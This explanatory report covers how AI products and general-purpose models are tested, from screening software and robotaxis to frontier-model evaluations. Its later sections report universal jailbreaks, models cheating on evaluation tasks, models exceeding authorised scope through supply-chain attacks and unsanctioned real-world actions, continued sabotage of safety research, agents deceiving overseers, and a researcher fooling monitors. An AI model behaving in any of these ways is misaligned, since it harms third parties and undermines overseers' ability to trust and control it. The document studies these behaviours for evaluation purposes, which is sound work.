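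A laboratory could instead have run the software on a large archive of scans from women whose later diagnoses were known, and measured far more cheaply how often it gives a cancer a high score. But radiologists decide whether to call a woman back for more tests, and the software might change how they work. They might read a scan less carefully if they know it has a low score, or start to ignore the software's marks after seeing too many false ones. The trial's results include these effects, which a laboratory would have to guess. Randomisation also gives a fair comparison with what would have happened without the product, which matters more to a hospital than the software's accuracy on its own.

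People also respond differently to the same software. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which AI assistance did not necessarily improve the work of weaker radiologists, while the stronger ones stayed strong. The Swedish result therefore applies to the whole arrangement tested, including Swedish radiologists and the rule for choosing one reader or two. The trial did not test using the software to replace both readers, and it can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. It would be sensible to test software on archives from many hospitals first, which is cheap and screens out bad products, and then run trials of the products that people will rely on for serious decisions.

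### How regulators approve a car that drives itself

A driverless car has no one to catch its mistakes as a radiologist might, so testing the product is much closer to testing its use. The difficulty is that the car will meet a wide range of situations. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum also adopted a global technical regulation. Both texts combine several kinds of evidence because each kind has an obvious weakness.

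On a test track, engineers can stage a dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and repeat it exactly. However, they can stage only a modest number of scenarios this way. In simulation, they can vary the child's speed, the light and the rain a million times, but the results are reliable only if the simulated sensors and pedestrians are realistic. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulations are credible, for instance by simulating the track tests and comparing the results. Tests on public roads expose the car to situations nobody thought to stage, though rare ones may never occur during testing. Auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers development, production and monitoring after release.

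The manufacturer brings all this together in a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the manufacturer must also keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting on them after release. The rules set no single pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The approving authority must therefore use a great deal of judgement, much as a notified body does under the AI Act.

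The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, which at first covered only small production series. These rules also combine audits, simulation, track tests and road tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states such as California decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers.

Road testing can't replace the other methods, because serious crashes are too rare. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on US roads. By the arithmetic used earlier for false matches, a company would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to be 95 per cent confident that its cars have a lower death rate. No company could do this before launch. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules but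 said the true test would come from experience on the road.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has more of that experience than almost anyone, with more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. Its own analysis found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo has an interest in the comparison, and the result depends on choosing human drivers on similar roads, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

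In the same month, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the problem recurred, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, when robotaxis drove into an active construction zone. The next day, another robotaxi briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing the traffic behind them.

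California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 20 November it announced two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The other concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes, from which Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways for now to prevent more of these incidents.

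The good crash record is compatible with the recalls because a crash rate averages over all the miles driven, nearly all of them on open roads, and doesn't count incidents without a collision. The people most at risk were construction workers, a tiny share of everyone the cars pass. Similarly, a good overall error rate in face recognition can hide a bad one for a small group. The specification was incomplete in this respect, since a low crash rate could not show whether the cars comply with road closures.

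Road tests could miss the failure at first because they covered too few trips. Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week in November, so eight incidents in just over five weeks is roughly one in 330,000 rides. Even if only one ride in ten used a freeway, a road test of 10,000 freeway trips would have had about a one in four chance of including such an incident.

That excuse doesn't work for the autumn, because after June Waymo knew about the hazard and could stage it on a track or in simulation as often as it liked. The most likely explanation is that its test scenarios covered too few of the ways road crews close a lane, or were too orderly. An adversarial tester with a few hundred traffic cones and a person in a police uniform might have found the remaining failures quite quickly.

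### Singapore's tests of business applications

Business software built on generative AI has no approval system like those for medical devices and cars, and there is less public evidence about it. The largest organised effort to have outsiders test it is probably the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from nine countries or territories and ten industries, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. The results, including 17 case studies, came out on 29 May 2025.

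The pilot tested whole applications because most work on AI testing had focused on the underlying models, and a model's test results don't apply to the products built on it. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that an application connects the model to a company's data, processes and other software, and each connection can fail. For example, a chatbot may give a customer the wrong refund policy because the search tool fetched last year's document, an error that no test of the model would reveal.

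The main difficulty in this field was the lack of a standard for what a good summary of a company's documents looks like. The testers and the company had to work one out together, and they could hardly borrow test questions from another firm. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, IMDA and the foundation concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. AI models have improved a great deal since then and can now do more of the marking, but they still can't determine how many wrong answers a bank's customers should have to accept.

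The pilot can't show how often business applications fail. The participating companies were willing to let outsiders examine their products, and probably took more care than most. Each pair designed tests for its own application, so the results can't be combined into one failure rate. The applications were already in use, which made the tests realistic but too late to keep a bad product off the market.

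IMDA drew on the pilot for a Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines, which the AI Verify Foundation released for consultation. The first version covers four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of private data and vulnerability to adversarial attack. Companies can use the kit as a common starting point for deciding what to test, but the acceptable error rate will still depend on how each company uses its application.

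## How must the tests change for a general-purpose AI model?

Each application in Singapore's pilot had a specific purpose, so the testers and the company could agree on what a good answer looked like. But people use the general-purpose language models that these applications were built on to write code, translate contracts, plan lessons and look up drug doses, and developers learn about many uses only after release.

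### What an ordinary product test loses

A product test's requirements come from the product's intended use. Bicycle helmets, for example, must absorb a blow because cyclists fall off. If a model has no specific intended use, a tester can still ask it thousands of questions and count the correct answers, but has no basis for deciding how many are enough. Some answers can't even be marked right or wrong without knowing the use. The lethal dose of a common painkiller is useful information for a nurse on a poisons helpline but dangerous for a teenager in distress. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify a model's reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses. That list gives testers a starting point, but it has no obvious end when a model can attempt almost anything.

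A model's outputs also vary from run to run, which matters more when it works as an agent. If a single mistake ruins a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will succeed in about 36 per cent of its attempts, while one that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step will succeed in about 82 per cent. A small improvement in reliability, or a few lucky runs, can therefore look like a new ability.

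The result also depends on the software around the model, which OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls the "harness". The harness gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and keeps track of its work. A model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed steps, but never finish it in a simpler one. Companies that build products on the model will write their own harnesses, most of which don't exist yet when the developer tests the model.

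Finally, some of a model's abilities appear only if testers work hard to bring them out, which isn't true of a helmet's strength. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on a cyber range, a practice network that the model tries to break into. The testers raised the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher limit.

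### From fitness for use to claims about risk

Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is fit for its purpose, so testers instead examine claims that it does not create particular dangers, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon. These claims don't cover quality, so a model could satisfy all of them and still translate contracts very badly.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three ways to argue that such a risk is acceptable. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harmful thing, that controls will prevent the harm even if it is able, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first argument requires a capability test, the second a safeguard test, and the third a test of how the model tends to behave.

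Companies' testing practices are most settled for capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes how internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then the measures that reduce the risk. OpenAI's recommendations cover both kinds of test but leave open how outsiders should test a model's behaviour.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field, so testers begin by removing anything that would hide the ability. A model that refuses to write malicious code scores zero on a hacking test, however skilled it is. Testers therefore prefer a version without refusal training or filters. If they can't get one, they should report how many tasks refusals affected.

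The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Testers might rewrite the instructions, add the tools a capable attacker would have, and let the model try again after a mistake. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* accuses developers of this. In some of their tests, the model lacked crucial tools, gave up too early or put the answer in the wrong format, all of which a real user could fix. Developers also have little incentive to improve elicitation, since a low score makes it easier to justify a release.

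OpenAI now calls avoidable under-elicitation, the failure to draw out a model's full ability, a measurement failure. If the score is still rising when the testers run out of budget, OpenAI wants them to report it as a lower bound. That is honest, but showing that a model is incapable requires an upper bound. Testers can only make an upper bound plausible, for instance by showing that ten times the effort barely changed the score.

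High scores can be wrong too. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may find a shortcut that satisfies the marking software without doing the task. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 6 hours. Counting successes that used such shortcuts would have raised the estimate to about 13 hours. Some tasks are also impossible because a file is missing or the official answer is wrong. Someone has to read samples of the model's work to catch these problems.

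OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack works in 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs only $500 on average.

### Studies of how much a model helps a novice

A capability score doesn't show what a model adds to what people could do without it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that evaluators ask whether access to the model makes a malicious user more likely to succeed, and whether this depends on the user's expertise.

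Uplift studies use a controlled trial to measure how much a model helps people perform a task. In the design the Frontier Model Forum describes, one group attempts the task with the model and another attempts it with existing resources, such as internet search. Researchers usually assign people to the groups at random. Participants may do the task on a computer or in a wet laboratory, where they handle biological materials. A laboratory trial costs far more, but it can show whether people who receive correct instructions can carry them out.

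These trials are limited because volunteers may be less determined than criminals, and a group new to the model may get less out of it than users will after six months' practice. In another report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) suggests that better automated tests could identify which models need more expensive assessments.

The choice of comparison group can decide the result. A new model will seem to add less if the control group can use last year's AI models as well as a search engine than if it can use only a search engine. Including older models is right for estimating what one release changes. But if every developer does this, a series of models could each add a little and together add a great deal, without any of them crossing the threshold. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar worry about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors.

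### Safeguard tests

In a safeguard test, testers switch the safeguards back on and attack the version of the model that users will get. They use the same methods as in any adversarial test and also need a threat model. OpenAI advises matching the effort to the attacker. With too little effort, testers could miss how severe an attack can become, and with too much, they could exaggerate the danger.

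Testers of general-purpose models look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. UK AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's coding agent to build a harness that inserted the pattern into each exchange automatically. Testers who had only typed requests by hand could have recorded the same weakness as minor.

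If the developer publishes the model's weights, a safeguard test adds very little. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer's filters don't run on other people's computers. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on the capability test.

### Behaviour tests

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes cases where the user means well but the answer is risky, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The tester judges whether the model did the right thing.

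Tests of agents examine what the model does on its own initiative. Testers might ask an agent to repair a program, let it edit both the program and the checks the program must pass, and count how often it deletes a check that keeps failing. They would vary the wording of the request, the tools and the deadline pressure, because a tendency that appears in only one artificial scenario may not predict how the agent behaves in real use.

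Strong elicitation is essential in a capability test but can ruin a test of behaviour. If an agent deletes a check after a tester has spent an hour hinting that it should, the result shows that the agent can delete the check, but not that it would do so without the hints. But testers who apply no pressure may never see what the agent does under pressure, and there is no agreed way to choose how much to apply. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

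Tests can also miss rare behaviour. A model that sabotages its user's work in one session out of 100,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of doing so during a test of 3,000 sessions. If people use it for a million sessions a day, it will sabotage work in about ten of them.

### Thresholds fixed beforehand

These results can't be used to make a decision until someone has said how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues explain how developers' safety frameworks should work. The company states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets thresholds in pairs, so that if a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a measure of control must reach a corresponding one. For example, if novices do much better at a biology task with the model, the filters must withstand a specified attack. A company that can't meet the control threshold should pause development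 or release until it can.

Companies should set these numbers, with a safety margin, before they test. Once a team knows the score and a launch date is near, it can nearly always find a reason to tolerate the score.

The frameworks that companies had published by 2025 fell well short of this. Stelling and colleagues compared 12 of them with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored them between 8 and 34 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody had yet identified. The second gap may be harder to close, because a company can only set a threshold for a danger it has already identified.

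### One claim, from threat model to decision

A developer might claim that its model does not give a low-skilled attacker substantial help with cyberattacks. Nobody can test that claim as worded, because "low-skilled", "substantial" and "cyberattacks" are too vague. The numbers below are only illustrations.

The threat model describes an attacker who can install software and follow a tutorial but can't write an attack program. They have an ordinary subscription to the developer's model, $1,000 and two weeks, and they want to break into a small company's network and lock its files for ransom. Without the developer's model, they would use a search engine and the AI models that anyone can already download. The developer needs separate claims about experts, governments and people who steal the weights. "Substantial help" means that the developer's model raises the share of such attackers who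 succeed by more than 10 percentage points.

The capability test can start cheaply. Testers remove the safeguards, put the model in a strong harness on a practice network, and give it a one-sentence instruction. If it regularly completes the attack for less than $1,000, a novice needs no skill and a trial would waste money. If it doesn't, the testers must continue, because a person might be able to help the model when it gets stuck.

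They then recruit 300 people with the right level of skill and give half of them the model without safeguards. If 8 of the 150 people in the control group succeed and 12 of the 150 with the model do, the increase is 2.7 percentage points. The testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true increase is below about 8 points, so the claim holds on capability alone. With only 30 people in each group, and two successes in the control group and three with the model, the increase would be similar, but the upper limit would be around 16 points and the trial would be inconclusive.

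The safeguard test is necessary if the increase is above 10 points or the testers can't rule that out. They test the product as sold. The testers should include experts even though the attacker is a novice, because experts publish jailbreaks that novices can copy. The developer sets the experts' hours in advance. When the experts find a way through the safeguards, someone with the attacker's skills tries to repeat it from written instructions. The result counts against the developer if, within the two weeks and the $1,000, that person regains most of the help the safeguards blocked before the company closes the account.

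| Help to novices, safeguards off | Attack on the safeguards that a novice can copy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 points, with 95% confidence | Makes no difference to this claim | Release |
| Above 10 points, or unclear | None found in the agreed hours | Release with these safeguards, and test again if they change |
| Above 10 points, or unclear | At least one | Hold the release until a repair passes a retest |

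A rise of more than 10 points without the safeguards would refute the claim if testers also found a way past the safeguards that a novice could copy. Evidence after release that unskilled criminals were succeeding because of the model would also refute it. An expert using the model to discover a new software flaw might be alarming but would not refute the claim, and neither would a jailbreak that produced only what a search engine already offers.

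The middle row is the weakest, since it relies on a search that found nothing. The strongest models of 2026 probably belong in this row. They are now so capable at hacking that their developers can hardly argue that the models lack dangerous abilities, so the safety claim depends almost entirely on the safeguards.

### China's question banks

China has kept much more of the ordinary product test. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which offer such services. They worked from TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document (translated by CSET) that already used question banks.

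The standard lists 31 risks. They include inciting people to subvert state power, obscenity, discrimination by age or region, and infringing privacy or copyright. It then sets these figures:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
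| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last question bank prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. It must include questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and on gender and health, subjects that a cautious developer might block altogether. The 90 per cent rule applies to the model's output before filtering, which may be why it allows one bad answer in ten.

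Fixed figures make the test easy to rerun, and a second assessor with the same questions and marking rules should get a similar score. But the assessor, often the provider, builds the question bank, so two services that both score 93 per cent may have been tested on questions of very different difficulty. The standard also has no rule for the margin of error. A model whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent would pass a sample of 1,000 about half the time, whereas the face verification plan described earlier would pass a product at the limit only 5 per cent of the time.

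The bank covers many risks but requires few questions on each, with a minimum of 50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the rest. Because no risk has its own pass mark, a model could fail all 50 questions on terrorism, or 2.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank, and still pass comfortably. The pass rates also measure only the content of answers, so they would not show the limits of the model's abilities, such as how much an attacker could achieve with it over two weeks.

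The standard is weakest at preventing developers from training for the test. It suggests using a bank of test questions to optimise the model and then testing it again. This is a reasonable way to improve a model, but if the final test uses the same questions, a high score may mean only that the model has learned them. The assessor must update the bank at least once a month, which helps if the new questions are different enough. A regulator could fix most of this problem by keeping its own secret bank, as NIST does with its photos.

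### Testing the developer's own claims

*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026), by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, proposes that evaluators working inside an AI company should try to verify or falsify the company's safety claims and report publicly. The paper is about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong evaluations and red teaming suggest it has no tendency to do so, that it never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally, and that someone would detect its reasoning if it turned subversive.

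Each claim needs different evidence. One log showing a model disabling a monitor would refute the claim about internal use. Evaluators could test the claim about detection by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the company's monitors catch. They would have to examine how the company rewarded the model to check the claim about training, because no test of the finished product can fully reveal this.

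This design covers one danger far more deeply than a question bank could, but it covers no others. A model that satisfied all four claims might still give out lethal doses. Extending the design to other dangers would also tempt developers to word their claims narrowly. Apollo reduces that problem for scheming by asking every developer to make the same four claims.

The biggest loss in testing a general-purpose model is repeatability. Two teams of evaluators could read different logs, try different scenarios and reach different conclusions, and there is no pass mark to decide between them. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming that a developer's own assessment supports its conclusions and retesting the model by independent methods. An evaluator who only reviewed the developer's assessment would miss whatever the developer missed, while independent retesting might produce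 a result that nobody else could reproduce.

On the other hand, it is much harder to train a model to pass this kind of test. There is no fixed list of questions to learn, and a developer that trained its model on the evaluators' favourite scenarios would leave traces in the training records. This protection depends on the evaluators having access to those records.

Nobody yet knows how well the design works. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced in November that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four areas. For now, question banks seem better suited to everyday content, where people can agree on what a bad answer is. Claim-based evaluation seems better suited to dangers that a list of questions is unlikely to expose. Neither amounts to certification. UK AISI considers the science too immature for an independent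 evaluation to show with confidence that a system is safe.

### What a product maker can reuse

The maker of the medicines chatbot can't run a trial on biological weapons and shouldn't have to. Barrett and colleagues assign each task to whoever has substantially better information or ability to do it. Under this rule, the model's developer runs the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and the chatbot's maker runs the tests on patients' questions.

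Capability results carry over best from a model to the products built on it. If testers removed a model's safeguards, tried hard to get it to plan a dangerous synthesis and failed, a chatbot that uses the same version probably can't plan one either. This holds only if the chatbot's maker has not retrained the model or given it stronger tools than the testers used. Connecting it to a specialist chemistry database, for example, could invalidate the earlier result.

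The developer's test results for its safeguards apply to the chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot keeps those safeguards. The chatbot's maker may have replaced the developer's filter with a cheaper one, or told the model to answer questions about doses that it would normally treat with caution. The chatbot may also read leaflets that customers upload, where an attacker could hide instructions. The maker should rerun the known attacks on the finished product and then look for new ones that its own additions make possible.

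Test results about a model's behaviour are the least safe to reuse, because new instructions can change how the model behaves even if its weights stay the same. A model that admits uncertainty in the developer's tests may stop doing so when the chatbot's standing instructions call for short, confident answers. If the chatbot can also order repeat prescriptions, the chatbot's maker has to test how it uses that ability.

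The maker has to test the chatbot's actual job from the beginning. For a customer service agent, Anthropic gives the example of tasks on refunds, cancellations and escalations (cases the agent should pass to a person). The medicines chatbot needs equivalent tasks on doses, drug interactions and symptoms that call for a doctor. The maker now has an intended use again, so it can set a pass mark as in any other product test.

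To judge what it can reuse, the maker needs to know which model version, tools, harness, safeguards and budget the developer used in its tests. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports include all of these. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for capability evaluations and that assessors design them differently, so a maker choosing between two models can't simply compare the developers' reports.

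## What have outside evaluators found in general-purpose models before release?

Developers of the leading general-purpose models now let a few outside organisations test many of them before release. Most published results come from UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. UK AISI announced in April 2024 that it had agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, and by the end of that year the two institutes had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Tests of newer models in 2025 and 2026 have found more serious problems, partly because the models are much more capable.

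### How long the safeguards hold

UK AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to break. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

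That improvement applies only to certain kinds of request. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of the institute's red team compared two attacks on the same model. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, while getting help with other harms took about 10 minutes. He attributed the progress to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models. If he is right, safeguards are strong where developers have invested in them. The maker of the medicines chatbot should probably plan for safeguards that can be broken in about 10 minutes, since few developers will have worked as hard on questions about medicines as on biological misuse.

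The hours required may also fall again. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, repeating the attack takes little effort.

The most informative case is GPT-5.5. UK AISI tested it before its release in 2026 and found the universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests described earlier. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), apparently describing the same exercise, reports that testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own campaigns with external testers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak.

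But UK AISI could not properly test that final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out. The article concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked. That is a little harsh, because outsiders did attack the final version. However, they worked for OpenAI, so this was still first-party assessment.

### What the models can do

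Models have improved quickly in UK AISI's biology tests. They first matched its human experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and by the time of the trends report they exceeded the experts by up to 60 per cent. UK AISI also found them up to 90 per cent better than experts at helping someone work out why a laboratory experiment had failed. In late 2024, models began to write accurate protocols for experiments, and these protocols have since proved feasible in a real laboratory.

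UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested the models' hacking ability on Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company network. Designers of cyber ranges usually plant a weakness for the model to find, but nobody had deliberately left one in Zero Energy, and specialists had reviewed the network's security design. Both models broke in with their cyber safeguards switched off. They were already on sale when the institute published the result on 1 December.

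A developer can't fix a result like that without making the model worse at programming, so it has to rely more heavily on the safeguards. The hours described in the previous section therefore matter more with each release.

METR has found it increasingly difficult to measure capability. Its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is an estimate of how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* gives a figure of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version, a second version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the text in which it reasons before answering.

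The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with such runs:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
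|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

Counting the shortcuts roughly doubled the estimate for GPT-5.4 but multiplied it by more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that it was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

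### What the models do when nobody asks

Several evaluators now look for harmful actions that the user never requested, and their results can contradict the developer's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its most aligned model, meaning the one that best keeps to what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

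UK AISI's testers reached the opposite ranking before release. They told GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and used other language models to simulate the entire setting, so that nothing it did could affect a real system. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, with the filters that should block such activity turned off. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra invented fake identities and pushed such code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2 per cent of the simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026).

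Both results can be true because the two tests used different scenarios. OpenAI designed its test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI system had gone beyond the limits of a cyber evaluation. A developer will work hard to prevent a repeat of a recent incident, so a test modelled on that incident may mostly measure whether the developer succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. UK AISI's figure of 29.2 per cent depends on how tempting the institute made its scenarios, and is weak evidence about ordinary use. The Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that in a minority of cases the model still went out of scope when the testers had stated the scope explicitly, which is harder to explain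 by the design of the scenarios.

Apollo Research also tested GPT-6 Astra. Apollo found that the model falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the Futurum Group reports. The software company MindStudio says Apollo had only about three days to test the model, which leaves little chance of catching rare behaviour.

In another UK AISI test, staff gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They deliberately left the internet connected and switched off safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 per cent, although with so few runs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 per cent. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that permissive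 conditions are normal when testers want to see the most a model can do. In this case, those conditions also meant that a test of capability accidentally tested the model's behaviour on the public. The institute no longer leaves the internet connected by default.

Anthropic had similar trouble with evaluations that a contractor built for it. A misconfiguration gave its models internet access during exercises in which they had been told they had none, and they gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*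 (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light in August while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had examined anything. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

UK AISI has also tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. In one version, testers placed the model partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, and the other models did so in 0 to 4 per cent, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its stated reasoning did not match what it did.

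### Models inside the companies

In its broadest study, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without waiting for a release. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

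METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going once the company made a serious effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

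A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. Current models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that these models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

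METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated and concealed things quite openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggests that the company would notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they might only have learned to hide it. This reasoning makes sense, but it means that no result from this kind of test would be simply good news for a developer.

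### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI's best-known published evaluation, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them as those built on the American models.

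CAISI did all of this testing after release. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI and anyone who wants to check its figures can test the models without the company's permission. Independent checks are useful because CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China and has an interest in the result. The finding matters less than it seems to for misuse by skilled people, who could retrain the model anyway. It matters more for businesses that build agents on such a model, because a hijacked agent would harm their customers.

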